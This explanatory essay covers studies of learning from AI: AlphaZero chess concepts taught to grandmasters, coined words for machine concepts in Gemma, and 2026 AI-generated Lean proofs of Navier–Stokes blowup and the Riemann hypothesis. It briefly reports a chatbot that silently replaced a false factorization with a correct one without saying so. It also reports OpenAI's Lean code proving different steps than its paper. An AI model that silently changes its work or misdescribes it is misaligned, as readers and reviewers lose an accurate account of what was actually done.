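A person can follow this plan once somebody points out the pawn. Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, and so is giving up a queen. What surprised the players was the way AlphaZero combined familiar ideas in places where they wouldn't have considered them. (Mathematicians have said something similar about a proof by an AI, which the next section describes.)

The concept itself is much harder to describe. A second puzzle for the same concept starts with a quiet queen move, and in one continuation White later gives up a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster clearly explained what the queen move achieved and called the later pawn advance "not natural". Schut and colleagues suggest that both plans use an opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends and often improve the placement of White's pieces. That description would fit many good plans, and the researchers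 admit that it may not be clear exactly what the two positions have in common.

They also found that this concept was related to two that people had already labelled, gaining space on the board and recapturing pieces, but this only slightly clarifies what the concept is. Yet the player who studied it improved from zero correct answers out of four to two. If that improvement was real, the player had learned to anticipate some of AlphaZero's moves even though no one could state the idea behind them.

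### Did the players learn the concepts?

With only four players and about a hundred answers, luck could have strongly affected the results. After the lessons, the players did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. If the 10 concepts on which scores changed were each equally likely to go up or down, a split of 8 to 2 or more uneven, in either direction, would happen about 11% of the time.

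That comparison leaves out the size of the gains, which averaged 0.85 of a puzzle per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average (a measure of how much it would vary if they repeated the study). But if they calculated it across the 13 concepts in the usual way, their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice that, so there was probably an improvement, but it is less certain than the reported error implies.

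The paper also describes no control group of grandmasters. To show that the players had learned particular concepts, the researchers could have had some of them study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test. They did make a similar comparison for the networks, using random positions.

Without such a comparison, the players may have learned only what kind of puzzle they were facing. A player who has just seen a dozen solutions in which the natural move was often wrong has good reason to reject the natural move in the next puzzle. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the improvement, but argue that top players look for unobvious moves anyway, so a reminder would help them less than it would help weaker players. This is plausible, but the players knew from the start that the puzzles were difficult, and one still got all 12 wrong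 in the first phase, so even a champion might have benefited from learning what sort of surprise to expect.

The researchers could better test whether the players had learned the concepts by giving them a mixed set of new positions and asking them to sort these by concept, or to say where a particular concept did not apply. A player who had only learned to distrust natural moves would do badly at both tasks.

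Other details of the study may have kept the players from doing as well as they could. They had a fixed amount of time and only four worked examples of each concept. They also couldn't try a different move and see how AlphaZero would reply, as a strong player who didn't understand a solution normally would. Schut and colleagues suggest allowing this in future work.

Outsiders can't settle these questions by reanalysing the study. The researchers have published the puzzles, but AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, and the players' individual answers are confidential. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say that any statistical conclusions would require a larger study.

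### How much of AlphaZero can't people learn?

If the players did learn the concepts, this would show that people can learn at least some unfamiliar ideas from a learned model. We still wouldn't know how many they can't learn, because before any player saw a puzzle, the researchers had removed the concepts they couldn't teach to a network.

The share of candidates that failed this stage, 97.6%, is a poor estimate of how many are beyond people. Schut and colleagues connect the figure with their rule that the student had to be a version of AlphaZero that rarely found the moves already. A candidate may therefore have dropped out because early versions of the program knew it, in which case it might be quite ordinary. The student was also a network that could adjust its weights over dozens of passes through the examples, while a grandmaster saw four examples and had years of habits to overcome.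 A person who already knows a related idea might easily learn some concepts that the student failed to learn, and some that it learned might be impossible for people.

The method could not have found every concept. It looks for one direction per plan, and only for directions in which few of the numbers matter. It could miss the concepts behind a plan that depends on several at once, or a concept that the network represents in a more complicated way. These concepts may well be the hardest for people to grasp, since the complexity that causes the method to miss them would also make them hard to teach.

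The players were also champions. Schut and colleagues chose them because they thought that only people at the limits of human knowledge could go beyond it. An amateur who saw the same solutions might learn nothing from them.

### New words for machine concepts

Chess players have words for the patterns they share. A "fork", for example, is a move that attacks two pieces at once, and players who know the word don't have to describe the situation every time. Nobody has a word for the pattern in AlphaZero's bishop detour. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think that people will need to coin words for such patterns if they want to understand learned models. (Kim also worked on the chess study.)

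They argue that familiar words can mislead. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the unit responds to what people mean by sentiment, but it probably differs in ways nobody has examined. A new word would remind researchers that they still have to find out what the unit does.

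Hewitt and colleagues grant that people may be able to describe any machine concept with enough existing words, but they think such long descriptions would make discussion impractical, as if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one. People also combine short words into new ones, such as "houseboat", which they can't easily do with paragraphs.

Hewitt and colleagues tried out the idea by adding new words to Gemma, Google's language model. A language model represents every word as a list of numbers. They created a list for each new word and trained it using pairs of answers in which one was better than the other. They changed nothing else in the model, so it behaves exactly as before whenever a user leaves the new words out.

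Their first new word was meant to control the length of answers. When they asked Gemma in plain English to ensure that an answer had between 400 and 600 words, or between 600 and 1,000, none of its answers to their test questions had the right length. When they replaced "ensure" with the new word, many more did.

The second word was for variety. They had Gemma guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of finding the right number within 10 tries. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 tries. With the new word in the request, its guesses varied much more and it found the right number far more often.

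These two words convey a human idea to a machine, whereas Schut and colleagues tried to convey a machine's ideas to humans. Hewitt and colleagues also made one word for that second purpose. They had Gemma score its own answers, and trained a word to stand for whatever the high-scoring answers had in common. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused, as it might refuse a dangerous request. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores.

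The new word helped people produce examples of Gemma's answers, but they learned something about Gemma by reading those answers and describing them in ordinary English. They used "effusive" and "refusal" for what the answers had in common. The effect was also small. Answers meant to be extremely good averaged 3.8 out of 5 by Gemma's own scoring, and those meant to be extremely bad averaged 3.2.

Hewitt and colleagues concede that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. A user could rely on the length word for years without knowing what it changes inside the model. A lender's staff could coin a word for whatever links browsers to repayment and still not know what that link is. New words can also slow readers down. Lage and colleagues found that an extra concept slowed readers far more than an extra line of rules.

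Scientists often make complicated behaviour easier to explain by naming a structure that keeps turning up, as Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) point out in *Explainable AI*. Their example is the Bessel functions, a family of curves that solve many equations in physics and engineering. An engineer new to the name can look up a definition and calculate with it. But the only exact definition of a concept from AlphaZero is a list of thousands of numbers, so a chess player would have to learn what the concept means from puzzles.

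## Mathematical proofs that can be checked but are hard to understand

AlphaZero's moves came with no supporting argument, so the grandmasters could only study them and try to work out their purpose. A mathematical proof is an argument, and software can check whether each step follows. In 2026, AI systems proved several famous conjectures, and the proofs passed such checks, but hardly anyone could explain why the results were true.

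*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's strict definition of a proof, which is about a century old. A proof is a list of statements, each of which either is an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements. If the list already contains A and "A implies B", the next line can be B. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to publish an article written this way. Mathematicians leave out whatever an experienced reader can fill in.

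A formal proof spells out every step. Most of the formal proofs in the news in 2026 were written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Its kernel, a small piece of code that applies basic rules of logic, rejects any proof with a gap. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

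### One fact proved two ways

The odd numbers add up to squares: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Here is a proof that this always happens:

1. The first odd number is 1, which is 1².
2. Suppose the first n odd numbers add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1.
3. The new total is n² + 2n + 1, which equals (n + 1)².
4. So if the pattern holds for one value of n, it holds for the next. It holds for 1, so it holds for every n.

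A program can easily check this four-line proof, and so can anyone who remembers some algebra. But a reader could accept every line and still think it a strange coincidence that the first n odd numbers add up to a square.

A square with n tiles along each side becomes one tile wider and taller when you add n tiles along one side, n along an adjacent side and 1 in the corner. That takes 2n + 1 tiles, which is the next odd number. Consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 therefore add up to squares, because each is the number of tiles needed to make the next larger square.

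Someone who has seen this can guess that cubes follow a similar pattern, which nothing in the four-line proof suggests. Enlarging a cube from n blocks per side to n + 1 takes three faces, three edges and a corner, or 3n² + 3n + 1 blocks. Starting from a single block, the first three enlargements add 7, 19 and 37 blocks, and 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 is 64, which is 4 × 4 × 4.

A person can follow the result logically from the four lines and intuitively from the tiles. For most of the history of mathematics, these two ways of following a proof were hard to separate, because nobody could check a proof without following its reasoning. Software can now check the steps, which gives a person good grounds to believe a theorem without following its proof in either way.

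### 166 pages about a fluid

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether an idealised fluid that starts out moving smoothly must always stay smooth, or whether its speed can rise to infinity in a finite time ("blow up"). This would happen if each doubling of speed took half as long as the one before. If the first took one second, the next half a second, the next a quarter and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit into two seconds.

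On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a blowup can happen. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, and translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. The proof lets an outside force push the fluid. The official statement of the problem allows this, but most people have the version without a force in mind. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving the problem, but OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

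Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem* (2026) describes the blowup as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. A vortex spins faster as it gets thinner, much as a skater does when she pulls in her arms. This picture gives some idea of what happens, but readers have to go to the proof to learn why friction inside the fluid, which evens out differences in speed, doesn't stop the vortex.

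Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof, largely because the Lean code had compiled, but had learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to get any human understanding out of the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that readers can't tell from the paper which parts are important and which are routine. He thought it could advance the field after "some serious re-writing".

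Tristan Buckmaster of New York University was harsher about the writing, but he had been working on the same problem and suspected OpenAI of using his approach, which the company denies. He also admitted that his own AI-assisted papers, rushed out in response, were not very well written. All of these comments come from the first two weeks, so they show only that experts couldn't learn much from the paper quickly.

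### The paper and the code are different

On 6 October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, reported that OpenAI's Lean code does not match its paper.

Lean can accept a formal proof even when the informal argument it was meant to check is wrong. Researchers showed this with a school-level theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof, which said that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². (When x is 0, the expression is 1 but the false factorization gives −1.) They asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean. It used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a valid proof that Lean accepted.

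The paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof differ more subtly. One step in the paper bounds how sharply a certain function can vary. The paper's argument controls a given number of the function's derivatives (its rate of change, the rate of change of that, and so on) using four more derivatives of the function it starts from. The Lean code needs five more, so it proves a weaker result, and it sums a different series to do so. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound on a term involving the fluid's pressure, using a substantively different argument.

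Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a real solution, and that OpenAI said its models might have come up with two distinct proofs. If they did, software has checked only the proof in the code, which hardly anyone can read, and not the one in the paper that people are trying to read. The paper would then be like a simplified copy of a lender's model, which can reach the same answer as the original for different reasons.

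Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop, and no program can solve it in every case. Their result is about the hardest cases, so a careful mathematician can still compare one paper with one piece of code, as they did.

### 722 papers in a day

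Also on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. The company claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release within four days in *On mass-produced math*. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such corrections normal for new mathematics.

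They found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems. But nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems, so passing the Lean check was only weak evidence that the model had solved them.

Readability was again a complaint. In Information Age (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems in the collection and told her that as a journal editor he would have put it straight in the bin. This is one reader's opinion of one paper out of 722, and the papers may vary a lot.

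### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many there are below a given number. For one million, the estimate is 78,628 and the true number is 78,498. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann showed that the size of the error depends on where the zeta function equals zero. The Riemann hypothesis says that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If so, the error grows roughly like the square root of the given number, which is about as slowly as it can.

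On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times (2026), he steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. He wrote in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

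Many reports also mentioned a written proof of more than 250,000 pages, but Alpöge later said the figure was a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes a post in which he explained that he had chosen to release only Lean code because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway.

### Who has checked it

Hindustan Times wrote in late November that no outsider had yet reported confirming that Alpöge's code states the real problem. In fact, the Lean and Mathlib communities had done so by 21 November. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) Their joint statement, which the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reproduces in full, gives four grounds for confidence:

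1. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem his code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

People therefore had to read only the statement of the theorem. They could leave the 17 million lines to software.

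The joint statement covers the original hypothesis. The code also proves a generalised version for a family of related functions, which Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also checked. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files passed Lean's kernel and that a second kernel found no errors. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic then posted two much shorter versions on 25 November. Rubinstein checked the shortest with six kernels, and Andrew Sutherland at MIT got the same result.

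As of early December, outsiders have thoroughly checked the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has published a complete version that people can read. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide derives the hypothesis from thirteen other statements, which it gives in classical terms but does not prove outright. Maynard said no human fully understood the proof yet, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the Clay institute had not decided whether to award its prize. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that some mathematicians who have won the Fields Medal were starting to understand the proof.

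Alpöge and Buckmaster's other claim of 20 November, a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force, is less secure. According to the Hindustan Times article *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, a key step depends on numerical data they had not released, so nobody else could fully check it.

### Bad writing, length and strange ideas

A proof can be hard to understand because it is poorly written, very long, or based on unfamiliar ideas. Each problem needs a different remedy, but complaints about AI proofs often don't distinguish between them.

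Gómez-Serrano complained about the writing in the Navier–Stokes paper. An author who understood the proof could fix that by saying which steps matter and moving the routine ones to an appendix.

The best-known proof that is difficult because of its length is that of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, long before these AI systems, using a computer to work through well over a thousand arrangements of countries.

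The plan of Appel and Haken's proof that four colours are enough for any map is easy to follow. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would have the fewest countries. That map couldn't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, merging that country into a neighbour would give a smaller map, which would need only four colours. When the country was separated again, its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving one for it, so the original map wouldn't need five. Appel and Haken listed arrangements of countries such that every map must contain at least one, and used a computer to show that the smallest five-colour map can't contain any of them. So no map needs five colours.

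The overall argument in the proof of the four color theorem is easy to follow, but few people would want to check all the cases by hand. A simpler proof in the 1990s still needed a computer to check hundreds of cases. Lee mentions that the theorem also got a formal proof in 2008, which gave people more reason to trust the result but didn't make the cases any more interesting to read.

The Riemann proof is also long, but much of its length was unnecessary. The last column of this table is based on someone reading a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day.

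| Version of the Lean proof | Lines | Days to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17 million | about 5,900 |
| Readable edition, 25 November | 300,000 | about 104 |
| Compact edition, 25 November | 76,000 | about 26 |

In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) thinks that whether a proof offers insight depends a lot on its size. He suggests that an AI may make a proof longer by failing to define a concept that it uses repeatedly. For example, a proof that repeats the same 50-line argument 1,000 times takes 50,000 lines. If it instead states the argument once and refers to it by name in one line each time, it takes 1,050.

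New concepts slowed readers in the experiment with aliens, but those readers used each concept for a few seconds, while mathematicians can use one for their whole careers. Letovsky's measure has limits. Sernau and colleagues' edition intended for human readers is about four times as long as the compact one. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) also warns that cutting the code doesn't make the proof easy to understand.

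It is too early to say how much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliar ideas. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes at length a note in which Alpöge describes one of the many suggestions from Claude that left him in awe. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Stepanov, depends on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial has the same root. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", transformations that number theorists already use. Claude suggested that the chain should have √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, which means 1,000 transformations in a row for the numbers up to a million.

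Alpöge expected this line to astonish other mathematicians. Specialists already know what a theta lift is and what Stepanov did, but the combination and the number of links in the argument were new to them.

One of OpenAI's October papers is similar. It proves a weaker result about the zeta function, excluding zeros from part of the region where they might have been. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving this result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. But the paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The chess champions reacted to AlphaZero's plans in much the same way.

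### Digesting a proof

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, has called for more attention to what happens after someone solves a problem. In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, he explains that people solving a problem naturally note where they got stuck, cite the work they drew on, and learn from their failures, so mathematicians never had to ask for these things separately. An AI can reach the stated goal without doing them, and somebody then has to do that work, which mathematicians call digesting the proof.

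Tao worries that solutions people haven't absorbed may do harm. Once a problem counts as solved, people have less reason to look for another proof that might teach them more. Much of the value of solving the Riemann hypothesis was supposed to come from the methods used to prove it. In a March interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because a solution seems to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

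*On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026), a physics paper, suggests that readers can start by isolating manageable pieces of a long machine proof and rederiving them by familiar methods, perhaps with help from an AI. Rubinstein's guide does some of this. It works through the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean code uses.

Rubinstein wrote the guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini, so it could differ from the code, as OpenAI's paper did. But that need not matter much in mathematics. An explanation of a refused loan is no use if it gives reasons that didn't affect the output of the lender's model. But if someone turns Alpöge's code into a complete and valid proof that people can read, that proof will show why the Riemann hypothesis is true, even if it differs from the code at every step. They can also spend years on it, unlike the grandmasters,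 and use Lean to check that the proof still holds after each simplification.

### Is an unread proof knowledge?

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton think that mathematicians have little obligation to accept proofs that can be checked but are hard to understand. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which they read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) defends the core of that argument, which is that readers make a proof trustworthy, so a proof that nobody can read cannot become trustworthy. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the argument to OpenAI's October release and write that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all".

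They point out that software can't tell whether a definition captures what people meant. In the 18th century Leonhard Euler found that the number of corners of a solid, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, equals 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a cube-shaped hole sealed inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. Mathematicians took another century to work out which solids the formula applies to. The objection is serious for the 722 papers, because nobody had compared their formal statements with the originals when Leech and colleagues wrote. It is much weaker against the Riemann proof, because experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

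DeMillo and Lipton also ask who checks the checker. In 2026, bugs in Lean caused it to accept false proofs, including a supposed disproof of a famous conjecture, and an independent checker called nanoda missed the errors too. Such errors are more dangerous when proofs build on each other. If a shared library contained a proof that 0 = 1, anyone could use it to prove any statement.

Rubinstein's first check used Nanoda as its second kernel, so it would not be enough on its own. But later checks used several more kernels, and two of the checkers in the joint statement have formal proofs that they can't accept a false result if standard set theory is sound. People also make mistakes when they read long proofs. Maynard was 98% or 99% confident in Alpöge's proof, and it would be odd to say he didn't know the hypothesis was true only because nobody had read the code.

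The remaining objection is about usefulness. DeMillo and Lipton say that a machine-checked proof conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified. William Thurston, another Fields medallist, wrote in 1994 that mathematicians should measure their success by whether they help people to understand and think more clearly (cited in The New Indian Express, *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*). By that measure the Riemann proof has achieved little so far. Still, that one bit is worth having, because many published theorems begin by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. DeMillo and Lipton reply that such theorems are valid either way. That is true, but their conclusions depended on the hypothesis, and the proof now shows that those conclusions hold.

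Calegari accepts that having a proof no longer means understanding it. He tells his students that understanding is the goal, but he defended Alpöge, Hindustan Times reports, because Alpöge claimed only to have found the proof, not to have composed it as an author normally would. Calegari thinks the real work on the hypothesis starts now. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

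DeMillo and Lipton propose a test in which an AI company picks one theorem and sends someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain it to mathematicians, defend the definitions and answer questions. The society accepts any reasonable abstract for its meetings, so a company could do this. By his own account in November, Alpöge could not yet have done this for the parts of the proof that came from Claude.
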